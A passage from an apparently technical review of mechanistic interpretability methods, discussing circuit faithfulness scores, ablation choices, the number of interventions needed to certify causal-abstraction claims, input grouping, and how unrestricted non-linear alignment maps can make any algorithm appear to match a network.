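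The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) attributes such extreme values to the measure rather than to major defects in the circuit. They arise when the full model has almost no preference between the names. For example, if the model prefers the right name by 0.01 on one prompt and by 4 on another, and the circuit prefers it by 1 and 3, the circuit scores 10,000 and 75 per cent. These scores average about 5,000 per cent, but dividing the circuit's average preference by the model's gives almost exactly 100 per cent. Dividing the averages avoids the extreme scores, but a circuit that is far too strong on some prompts and far too weak on others can then score 100 per cent.

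### What to put in place of the ignored parts

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation method partly determines what the circuit has to explain. They use a tiny compiled transformer that computes, at each character in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Replacing that signal with zeros makes the network fail, so the connection belongs in the circuit under that method. But it doesn't belong if the replacement comes from another string, because the positions are the same and nothing changes.

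The choice of replacement values had already misled researchers. An earlier comparison of three automatic methods for finding circuits judged them against the circuit required when activations are replaced with zeros, although the methods used replacements from other inputs. All three seemed to make mistakes, but their results were perfect when Miller and colleagues judged them against the circuit required under the replacements they used.

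The CAE has the same difficulty, because random noise, like zeros, can destroy a steady signal that the rest of the network needs. The error then rises even if the explanation is right about everything that varies between inputs. Similarly, in the unreachable-value case, disturbing unmapped variables raised the correct explanation's error and made it harder to distinguish from the broken one. Replacing activations with ones from real inputs avoids this but misses dormant paths such as the XOR leak. Noise is better when a new kind of input might open such a path, while real activations are better for explaining how the network handles familiar inputs. Neither helps if the alignment itself is contrived, a possibility that Méloux and colleagues concede the CAE cannot rule out.

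Later work confirms that the choice of ablation can change which circuit looks best. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They called a circuit better if, on new prompts, it more often gave an acceptable answer, which in most tasks meant the full model's answer. The worse circuit often scored higher on faithfulness, which they measured by comparing the full range of output probabilities. When replacement values came from other prompts, this happened in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs on four tasks in trained language models, depending on the method used to find the circuits. Choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score led to an average loss of two percentage points or less. Among altered versions of a circuit that completes a range of years, the share of wrong choices rose from 4.4 per cent with values from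 other prompts to 53.4 per cent with zeros, and the circuit chosen using zeros was on average 25.5 points worse.

To find the cause, Geng and colleagues took 100 of these wrong choices and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, the better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness, including on new prompts. They tried up to 50 restorations per case and counted the case as a success if any one worked. This shows that replaced signals can cause a wrong ranking, but not that restoring signals generally corrects one. They also used ablation to decide which circuit was better, replacing the outside signals when they compared answers, so some of the disagreement is between two imperfect tests.

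*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this research, supports several kinds of ablation and reports a score for each. This shows when a result depends on the method, but agreement between scores does not prove that a circuit is faithful. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), a manually identified circuit for the task with two names had a faithfulness of 0.956 when average activations were used as replacements. It and three automatically found circuits kept at least 97 per cent of the model's correct choices. But when the full model chose the wrong name, the manual circuit made the same mistake only 15.2 per cent of the time. One of the automatic methods reached 51.4 per cent with replacements from other prompts, and on a task about completing Python documentation, a circuit reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers. Some circuits therefore reproduce errors much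 more often than the manual one, but its low rate is a serious flaw despite its high faithfulness score, especially for someone who wants to know why the model goes wrong.

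## What a finite sample of interventions can establish

Nobody can run every possible intervention on a large network. A computer can check all one million pairs of inputs in the adding example, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of length ten. An IIA for such a model is therefore an estimate from a sample of swaps, and its value as evidence depends on how many swaps the researchers ran and how they chose them.

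### Catching rare errors

Suppose an algorithm is wrong on a fraction p of all swaps, and a researcher draws n swaps independently at random. Each draw misses the error with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring that down to 5 per cent, n has to be about 3/p:

| Share of swaps on which the algorithm is wrong | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|
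| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 531,441 | about 1.6 million |

Networks A and B, which misread a sum of 18, fail on 1 per cent of swaps. A researcher who runs only 100 swaps on either network has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failure and reporting an IIA of 100 per cent. In the last row, only one of the swaps that replace both variables in the hierarchical equality task fails. In that case, drawing swaps at random takes three times as many runs as checking every swap once.

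If 299 random swaps produce no failure, the researcher can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the algorithm is wrong on less than about 1 per cent of swaps, but not that it is never wrong.

The formula also assumes independent draws, and reusing inputs breaks that assumption. Networks A and B fail only when the source input begins with two nines. A researcher who draws 1,000 independent pairs will almost certainly find the fault. Pairing ten sources with 100 bases each also gives 1,000 swaps, but there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the ten sources begins with two nines.

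Méloux and colleagues tested how the sample size needed to detect an error depends on the error's rarity. They used compiled transformers that rank the numbers in lists of 2 to 15 numbers, and gave each a wrong explanation, which assigns the highest rank to the first number whenever it is the smallest. In a list of length ℓ, that happens with probability 1/ℓ. As predicted, the number of interventions needed to detect the error 95 per cent of the time grew in proportion to ℓ. They put this number at about 2.5ℓ, but the formula above gives nearly 3ℓ, and 2.5ℓ interventions would still miss the error about 8 per cent of the time in long lists. Rarer errors therefore take more interventions to find, but a larger network doesn't by itself make an error harder to find.

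In most of their systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a broken explanation from a correct one. The simulated gas needed more because its results vary more from run to run. Thirty is not a safe general rule. By the formula, a sample of 30 misses an error that affects 1 per cent of interventions about three times in four, and it reaches a 95 per cent chance of detection only for errors that affect nearly a tenth of interventions. Many of the benchmark's planted errors, such as reversed ranks, affect a much larger share than that. The comparison also used scores from a correct explanation, and nobody has a correct explanation of a trained network.

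### Stopping early and looking for failures

Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, adds a guaranteed margin of error to scores such as IIA. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and how likely each is. Each test gets a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the network and the algorithm agree. The method can then certify, for example, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average score over everything the claim covers is at least 0.90.

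The simplest margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1:

margin = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

Here δ is the accepted chance of being wrong, such as 0.05. With 5,000 tests the margin is 0.019, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400 tests.

This formula is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people look at the results after 100 tests, then after 500, and may stop when the score looks good, and each look adds another chance of being misled by luck. Asiaee's first solution splits δ over all possible stopping points, allowing 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth test. These amounts add up to at most δ however long the experiment runs, so the researcher can look after every test and stop at any time. This widens the margin after 5,000 tests from 0.019 to 0.046.

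A second solution, based on betting, usually gives a narrower margin. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5 per cent. The method therefore rules out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. When the scores hardly vary, it rules out wrong values of m quickly.

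Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. This would bias a plain average, so the results are weighted to correct for it. Suppose someone testing Network A suspects sources that begin with two nines, and takes 30 per cent of the draws from them and the rest at random. Such sources then make up 30.7 per cent of the draws instead of 1 per cent, so each failure counts as 0.033 of a failure. The estimated error rate is still 1 per cent on average, but nine draws are enough for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure, compared with 299 when all draws are random.

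Asiaee tried the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits, comparing the full network with simplified versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one hidden layer. Each test took two images and, with a fixed probability, replaced each kept unit's value on one image with its value on the other. It then compared the answers of the full and simplified networks.

| How the layer was simplified | Agreement, half of units swapped | Agreement, a tenth swapped | Tests to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Tests to certify 90%, betting |
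|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing random units | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

The last two columns give the results for swapping a tenth of the units. Even an unaltered copy of the network took 64 tests with the betting method, so the first result is as fast as possible in this set-up. Asiaee also checked the guarantee by inspecting the interval after every ten tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs, the 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 per cent of the time.

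On the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", circuits of 3 to 13 of GPT-2's attention heads (components that move information between words) recovered about 96 to 97 per cent of the model's preference on average. The betting method needed 357 tests to certify that the largest circuit's average recovery was at least 95 per cent, while 2,000 tests were not enough using Hoeffding's inequality. But the score counts any recovery above 100 per cent as 100, so it does not show the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found in circuits for this task.

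Concentrating tests on likely failures did not reduce the median number needed. To show that a poor simplification agreed less than 70 per cent of the time, random sampling took a median of 88 tests, and a sampler that learned from earlier failures took 118. To certify 90 per cent agreement in a borderline case, random sampling took a median of 1,217 tests and the other sampler took 3,800. These comparisons used only five runs each, and the failures were common enough for random sampling to find easily, so the results don't show how many tests the second sampler would save when failures are rare.

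The guarantee covers a single claim chosen in advance. A researcher who tests 20 layers and reports the best one is likely to pick a lucky result. Asiaee's simplest correction divides δ, the allowed probability of error, by the number of candidates, so each of the 20 layers needs a 99.75 per cent interval instead of a 95 per cent one. A certified average also guarantees little about the worst case.

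### Claims that need too many tests, or infinitely many

For some claims, no sample is large enough. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out which claims these are and how much the others cost. They consider every possible mechanism that would make a claim false, and find the one that is hardest to distinguish from the real network using the permitted experiments. The quantity D* is the average amount of information that one test gives for telling the two apart, if the researcher chooses the tests as well as possible. If D* is zero, no number of tests can establish the claim. Otherwise, any procedure that is sure to confirm the claim eventually needs an average of at least

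ln(1/α) / D*

tests, where α is the accepted chance of confirming a false claim.

For example, the three networks that add three digits correctly give the same outputs on every input. If the only permitted tests are ordinary inputs, D* is therefore zero for any claim about which of the three a researcher has. In a similar pair constructed by He and colleagues, a network with feedback and a simple chain give identical outputs two steps after the input. Input–output tests at that delay can never distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

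When D* is above zero, the number of tests needed depends on how close the true value is to the claimed threshold. If swaps at some location succeed 94 per cent of the time, proving that they succeed more than 90 per cent of the time takes at least 293 tests. If they succeed 91 per cent of the time, it takes at least 5,230. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tests.

He and colleagues found large differences of this kind between GPT-2 and five models with the same design but different random starting weights. They looked for the smallest set of attention heads that, when swapped, made the model give the source's answer more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-2 needed three heads, which succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, and certifying the claim took a median of about 94,000 interventions. The other five models each needed only two heads. In one of them, the two heads succeeded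 96.3 per cent of the time, and 528 interventions were enough. All six models are at least 98.9 per cent accurate on the task despite these differences, so a certificate for one model doesn't carry over to another that behaves the same way.

Researchers usually estimate each candidate set's success rate on a batch of prompts and check whether any exceeds the threshold. He et al. tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000. Their procedure, which keeps testing until the evidence is strong enough, accepted none in 3,600 attempts.

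They then audited seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim, they recorded it and predicted how much testing it would need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, and the amount of testing was within the predicted range for 89 per cent of those certified. This is good evidence that researchers can predict how much testing such claims need. It is weaker evidence about how often such claims are true, because the audits covered only claims that a pilot study had already supported and that were feasible to test.

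It also takes far more interventions to show that no smaller explanation would work than to show that a small one does. To show that three heads are enough, a researcher needs only one set of three that works, but showing that two are not enough means ruling out every pair. In a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, establishing the first claim for a task about capital cities took 100 interventions, and establishing the second took about 114,000.

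### Circuits that change with the data

The sample can also affect which explanation researchers find. To find a circuit, they typically score each connection by its effect on the output, average the scores over many prompts, and keep the connections with the largest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that in GPT-2 the effect of a typical connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a fast approximation that researchers often use instead of exact measurements, the variation was often larger than the average.

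They then searched for circuits repeatedly on slightly different data. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Redrawing prompts at random from the same set, with repeats allowed, gave an average overlap of 0.56. New prompts of the same kind gave 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn samples.

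Changing the method's settings could make a much larger difference. On the task of completing a range of years, two settings of the same method gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections in a small Llama model. The circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they disagreed with the full model on almost the same share of prompts, 19 and 20 per cent, so their scores give no reason to prefer either. Méloux and colleagues caution that such instability could come from noise or from several circuits explaining the behaviour equally well.

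*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* presents a better way to score connections. With this method, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more, but they still differed depending on how the task was phrased. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, the circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Averaging over more prompts of both kinds would make the circuit more stable, but it might not describe how the model handles either kind. The paraphrasing experiment that gave an overlap of 0.80 did not include this task.

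### When to change the interventions instead

More data makes an estimate more precise, but it can't correct a poor choice of interventions. In Asiaee's experiment, even the best simplified network agreed with the original much less often when half of the units were swapped than when a tenth were. More tests would make each figure more precise but wouldn't remove the difference between them, because they measure agreement under different interventions. Asiaee therefore recommends reporting scores for several sets of interventions, from weak to strong.

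In the XOR leak, a more extreme case, p is zero for swaps of the mapped variables, so any number of swaps would give an IIA of 100 per cent. If the experimenter also sets the unmapped variables at random, p is a quarter, and 11 tests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error.

Choosing interventions well can also reduce the number of tests needed. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes a procedure that starts with 64 candidate explanations of an image-processing network. At each step, it considers the interventions for which the remaining candidates make different predictions, runs the one that requires the fewest resources, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. In one set of experiments it never needed more than six steps, the number needed to reduce 64 candidates to one by repeated halving.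 The procedure works only if the right explanation is among the candidates and the permitted interventions can distinguish it from the others. For one group of networks, the procedure used edits to the images and selected an explanation that predicted the response to every permitted edit but was wrong about the network's internal structure. More edits of the same kind could not have exposed the mistake, but an intervention inside the network might have.

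## Models that are faithful on only some inputs

When an algorithm's IIA is imperfect, the failures may be concentrated in one kind of input, as they were in Networks A and B. An algorithm with a middling IIA may therefore describe the network accurately on some inputs but not on the rest.

### Coverage and faithfulness

Coverage is the share of inputs that a high-level model is meant to explain. Faithfulness is how well the model matches the network on those inputs. Models with the same overall score can differ in coverage and faithfulness. On a true-or-false task with 100 inputs, a useless alignment would score about 50 per cent.

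| Network | IIA within the first 50 inputs | IIA on all other pairs | Overall IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 98% | 50% | 62% |
| E | 62% | 62% | 62% |

For Network D, a researcher can limit the claim to the first 50 inputs, which gives 50 per cent coverage and an IIA of 98 per cent. Leaving out inputs doesn't help for Network E, because its failures are spread evenly. The overall score also understates how well the algorithm describes Network D, because pairs with both inputs from the first half make up only a quarter of all pairs.

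A high average can also hide a mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B on two unrelated tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box, and then on an equal mixture of the two. The scores measure faithfulness in the narrow sense used for circuits, where 1 is perfect.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
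|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task's prompts, but the mixed circuit does well on both. All but 2 per cent of its connections appear in at least one of the single-task circuits, so it is mostly a combination of them. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores could easily conclude that the model handles both tasks in the same way.

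### Combining several algorithms

In their 2020 experiment on "dance" and "move", Geiger and colleagues searched for groups of inputs on which the network exactly matched the causal model. They required each group to contain both possible relations between the words. If every example had the same relation, no swap should change the output, so the network would pass even if the swapped activations had no effect. For a harder sentence task in 2021, they similarly required each group to include at least one swap that should change the answer.

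Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider exact groups too rigid, since a single failed swap disqualifies a group. They allow some failures and use different algorithms to model the network on different inputs.

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and compared seven algorithms. Each algorithm has one intermediate variable, which is one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. They found using DAS that the network keeps the three numbers separate up to layer 4 and has only the full sum by layer 11. In between, the algorithms that use single numbers or partial sums fit only some of the time. They conclude that at a given layer the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. The algorithm that uses the full sum had an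 IIA of 100 per cent in every layer, but they call it trivial because it leaves out all the steps.

They combine the algorithms as follows:

1. For each algorithm, test every pair of inputs in both directions.
2. Rank the inputs by how many successful swaps they take part in, and add them to a set in that order for as long as the set's IIA stays above a chosen threshold.
3. Keep the algorithm with the largest set, and remove its inputs from the pool.
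4. Repeat until no algorithm can take any more inputs, then give the rest to the trivial algorithm.

Coverage, called "strength" in the paper, is the share of inputs that don't go to the trivial algorithm. Requiring a higher IIA usually lowers coverage. On the addition task, the combinations tested at layer 7 covered more inputs than any single algorithm when the required IIA was between 90 and 100 per cent, but had no advantage at 80 per cent.

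Their second task has 64 logical expressions, such as "not (not X and Y)". At layer 10, with a required IIA of 100 per cent, some algorithms covered at most half of the inputs on their own, but two of them combined covered 75 per cent. Another combination covered 88 per cent. With a required IIA of 80 per cent, every algorithm covered all the inputs on its own.

That last result is weaker than it looks. X differs in half of the pairs and affects the answer in only half of the expressions, so swapping X should change the answer a quarter of the time. A swap that does nothing therefore has an IIA of about 75 per cent. Even the results at 100 per cent should be read with caution, because the method doesn't require any swap within a set to change the output. X is true in half of the expressions, and a set of just those could score 100 per cent even though swapping X would never change its value.

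The method also ignores swaps between inputs in different sets. It produces a list of inputs for each algorithm instead of a rule for recognising them, so it can't be used to determine which algorithm applies to a new input.

### Grouping inputs by which swaps work

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, add such a rule. They start with one algorithm and find out where it works:

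1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for a variable, with DAS or another method.
3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point. Join two inputs with a line if swapping the variable gives the predicted output in both directions.
4. Look for a large group in which at least 98 per cent of the pairs are joined. Remove it and look for another, up to a set number of groups.
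5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest possible group is too slow on a big graph, so the method uses a shortcut. It starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely connected, stopping when the density would fall below 98 per cent. The classifier can use features that people have labelled, such as the position of a word, or features from a sparse autoencoder.

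The density of the graph can be lower than IIA, because a pair of inputs is joined only if the intervention succeeds in both directions. If 24 per cent of pairs are joined, IIA can range from 24 per cent, if all the remaining pairs fail in both directions, to 62 per cent, if they all fail in only one.

### How the groups reveal a missing variable

Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small, which they trained on a logic task with six symbols. The answer is "(p and q) or r", where:

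- p is true if the third and fifth symbols differ
- q is true if the first and sixth differ
- r is true if the second and fourth match

They deliberately began with an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. As expected, DAS found an almost perfect match for this variable at the end of the prompt, but it also found a partial match earlier in the prompt, with an IIA of about 0.78.

The graph for this earlier location splits into two groups, one where "p and q" is always false and one where it is always true. When "p and q" is false, the answer equals r, so a location that stores only r looks as if it stores the answer. The algorithm therefore needs "p and q" as a separate variable.

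The score supports this explanation. If the location stores only r, and p, q and r are each true half the time, the expected IIA is about 81 per cent, close to the observed 78. When r is true in the source, the swap gives "true", as the algorithm predicts. When r is false in the source, the swap gives the predicted answer only if "p and q" has the same value in both inputs, which happens 62.5 per cent of the time.

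Both groups have a high IIA, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness in the group where "p and q" is true. The answer there is always true, so no swap within the group should change it. The other group contains both answers, so swaps within it test the causal model.

Li and colleagues then repeated the process with "p and q" as the variable. They found a nearly perfect match at one location and a partial match at an earlier one. When they grouped the inputs at the earlier location, p was always false in one group, which suggested that p was the next missing variable. Since "p and q" is also always false in this group, the useful evidence is the group's boundary rather than its IIA. They conclude that the network computes "(p and q) or r" in that order, rather than the equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)".

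This is a favourable case, because the researchers knew the formula and could recognise what separated the groups. Li and colleagues acknowledge that large groups may be hard to find when several variables interact.

### Remembering who filled the cup

Their second test used a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, on entity binding, the task of tracking which things in a text go together. Each prompt has ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The proposed algorithm finds the position of the right statement in the list, then retrieves the name from that position.

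Li and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector at the end of the prompt in layer 15. Only 24 per cent of pairs from 512 prompts gave the predicted answer in both directions. The graph showed which prompts the algorithm worked on. One group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements or the last, and the rest were mostly about the six in between.

They then used classifiers to select new prompts on which the algorithm should work:

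| How the classifier selects prompts | IIA on selected prompts | Pairs right in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the statement | 90% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 98% | 97% |

These results are much stronger than those for a group in which no swap should change the answer. The first classifier selects questions about four positions, so most swaps between them should change the answer. If the questions are spread evenly over the ten positions, its coverage is about 40 per cent. The second classifier has a higher IIA, but a stricter selection would also raise the IIA, so a fair comparison must include the coverage of both. The rule based on position is also easier to apply, since anyone can check it by reading the prompt.

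Rai and colleagues found a similar effect of position in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. A circuit identified using questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on new questions of that kind, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

### What the model does in the middle of the list

The pattern that Li and colleagues recovered was already known. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had found it by comparing results for each position, and had also worked out what happens in the middle of the list. They propose that models use three mechanisms at once:

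- The positional mechanism retrieves whatever is at a certain position in the list.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the word in the question and retrieves what goes with it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

To separate the mechanisms, the researchers designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer after a swap. In the base prompt of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is about Tim, so the answer is tea. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann.

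| Mechanism | What the swap carries over from the source | Answer in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | second in the list | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

In the last row, the swap might instead have copied the source's answer, which is also "pie". To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used sources whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the base. The model no longer gave the source's answer after the swap, but it did when they made the swap one layer later. The swap at the earlier layer therefore moved a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base, rather than the answer itself.

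With 20 groups of words in the list, the positional mechanism alone accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2B's answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers were near the predicted position, which suggests that the model represents position imprecisely there. The researchers found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They then built a causal model that adds the three mechanisms together. It gives each possible answer a score:

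score = positional weight × closeness to the predicted position + lexical weight, if the lexical mechanism picks it + reflexive weight, if the reflexive mechanism picks it

Closeness follows a bell curve that can be wider in the middle of the list. The weights and the width were fitted to Gemma-2-2B's behaviour after swaps. The predicted and actual probabilities of the answers were then compared on held-out combinations of positions. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match. In this task, each group has three words, and the columns show which one the question asks for.

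| Causal model | First word | Second word | Third word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Position only, blurred | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that their full model averages 0.95, while the prevailing view, which uses only exact position, averages 0.44. But exact position puts all the probability on one answer, so it does worse than treating every answer as equally likely. Spreading that probability over nearby positions raises the average to about 0.76. Adding the other two mechanisms contributes the remaining 0.19, which is a large improvement.

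Unlike the grouping method, this model covers the middle of the list as well as the ends. It is also more complicated, with 44 fitted numbers for a list of 20 groups. The researchers averaged the probabilities over 150 swaps for each combination of positions before comparing them, so the model may predict individual swaps less well.

### Cities that share a language

In their other test on a language model, Li and colleagues used RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities. They looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that stores a city's language separately from its continent, country, latitude, longitude and time zone, using a version of DAS that trains swaps to change the language and leave the other facts alone. On held-out data, the IIA was only 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of pairs were right in both directions.

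The graph nevertheless contained two dense groups, one mostly of English-speaking cities and the other mostly of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. The remaining cities had a very low IIA. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features predicted a new city's group with 90 per cent accuracy.

Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment separates a few major languages but doesn't capture language in general. The evidence supports the second claim better than the first. Within a group of English-speaking cities, swapping the language should change nothing, so a swap with no effect would pass every test. Such a swap would fail between any two cities with different languages, and the languages with the most cities would form the largest groups. The 98 per cent therefore doesn't show that the chosen activations store English or Spanish. Under the rule that Geiger and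 colleagues used in 2020, a group with only one language wouldn't count.

The low overall score may also be due more to the alignment than to the causal model. On MIB, DAS averaged 63 per cent for language in the same network. The two experiments used different training and test pairs, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to justify trying other alignments first.

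### Can grouping rescue any algorithm?

Researchers who can choose which inputs to include may be able to make a wrong algorithm look right. In the extreme case, they put each input in its own group, which leaves nothing to test. But a false claim can also pass the test when the groups are large and together cover every input.

In the network that adds b and c first, a researcher might wrongly pair S = a + b with the unit that stores a. A swap then gives the predicted output only if the base and the source have the same b, so the IIA is 10 per cent. If the inputs are sorted into ten groups by the value of b, every swap within a group succeeds, so the IIA and coverage are both 100 per cent. This happens even though the pairing is wrong, because b is constant within each group and no swap there can distinguish a unit that stores a from one that stores a + b.

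Li and colleagues' main safeguard is to predict which groups unseen inputs belong to. This protects well against groups that arise by chance, although large chance groups are unlikely anyway. If 24 per cent of the pairs among 512 prompts were joined at random, the expected number of fully connected groups of nine would be less than 0.001, and a group covering four of the ten positions in the entity binding task would contain about 200 prompts. But prediction doesn't help with the false claim about S, because a classifier could read b from any new input and identify its group without error.

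Limiting the number of groups helps. With at most two groups, the false claim covers only 20 per cent of the inputs, while the positional algorithm covers four positions with one group. The right limit depends on the task, but a researcher who sets it before looking at the results can't add groups until the coverage looks good.

In the example, all swaps between groups fail, which shows that the explanation is missing something that differs between the groups. The missing part is b here, and it was "p and q" in the logic task. Reporting the IIA between groups as well as within them would therefore make a rescued algorithm much easier to spot.

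Dividing inputs can also suggest differences that aren't there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched for circuits that copy a repeated sequence, using common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The circuits found with rare words were larger and had different connections. But connections found with only one kind of word also helped with the other, and activations could be swapped between common and rare words. The paper found no reliable evidence that the models process the two kinds of word differently.

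They also trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same tests did find a difference in those networks. The tests on word frequency could still have missed small effects, because they could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher who finds separate explanations for separate groups therefore needs to test each explanation on every group before concluding that the network uses more than one method.

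## How much freedom the alignment map may have

Sorting inputs into convenient groups can make a wrong algorithm look right, and so can choosing convenient coordinates. DAS only rotates a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows the alignment map to be any invertible function of them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any such function is allowed, a network that performs a task matches every algorithm for that task, under a few conditions.

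### What the theorem assumes

The theorem has five premises:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. Sentences and digital images qualify.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some set of activations in that layer makes the network give that answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables gets its own unit, in the right order, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
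- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The conclusion is that each layer has an invertible map that makes the algorithm an exact abstraction of the network. The match holds for every value the network can reach through ordinary inputs and swaps, including swaps of several variables at once. The maps must leave the input and output unchanged, so "every algorithm" means every algorithm that gives the right answers. Such algorithms can differ only in their intermediate steps, which interpretability researchers want to understand.

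Some simple networks violate the premise that different inputs give different activations. For example, the network that adds b and c first has one unit for a and one for b + c. The inputs (4, 5, 6) and (4, 6, 5) both give activations of 4 and 11. Since S = a + b is 9 for the first input and 10 for the second, no map, however complicated, can recover S from that layer.

Larger networks seem to satisfy the premise. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialized transformer does so with probability one if its arithmetic is exact. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small network trained on hierarchical equality and found no two with the same activations. The smallest distance between two inputs was 0.085, but the smallest distance between two inputs' activations in the third layer was only 0.0003. The activations still differ, which is enough for the theorem, but a map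 that relies on such small differences may be hard to learn.

### Why the proof works

A small change to the adding network is enough to meet the premises. Suppose its second unit stores b + 1.01c instead of b + c, and the network rounds its output down. Every sum is still correct, and each of the 1,000 inputs now has its own activations. The network still doesn't compute a + b at any point, and pairing S with the unit for a gives an IIA of 10 per cent. The following map raises it to 100 per cent:

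1. Write each input as a three-digit number, so that (1, 2, 3) becomes 123. The map sends the activations for that input to the coordinates (123, 123). Each coordinate alone now identifies the whole input.
2. Pair S with the first coordinate. Its value is the sum of the first two digits.
3. To swap S from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3), replace the first coordinate. This gives (456, 123), a mixture that no ordinary input produces.
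4. The map must now turn this mixture back into activations. Since no input produces it, the researcher can choose any activations that the map doesn't already use. The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the researcher chooses 12.456123 and 0, which the network adds and rounds down to 12.

The same method works for every other mixture. The digits after the decimal point give each mixture its own activations, so the map can be undone. The map can pair off the remaining possible activations in any way. By choosing different activations in the last step, a researcher could match the same network to the algorithm that adds b and c first, or to any other algorithm for adding three digits.

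The general proof applies this pattern layer by layer. One coordinate identifies the source input and a spare coordinate identifies the base input, which together determine what the algorithm would output. The map then assigns activations that produce that output. There are always enough values to do this because real numbers far outnumber inputs.

In effect, the map is a table of the algorithm's answers. The network's own calculation matters only when the base and the source are the same input, as they are in 1,000 of the million swaps. A network that got nearly every sum wrong could therefore still have an IIA of 99.9 per cent, as long as it kept its inputs distinct and could produce every answer from some activations.

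### Networks that have learned nothing

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn such maps from examples. They compared individual neurons, rotations as in DAS, and non-linear maps. The non-linear maps were reversible neural networks, which they could make more powerful by adding layers or units. They scored every map on swaps it had not been trained on.

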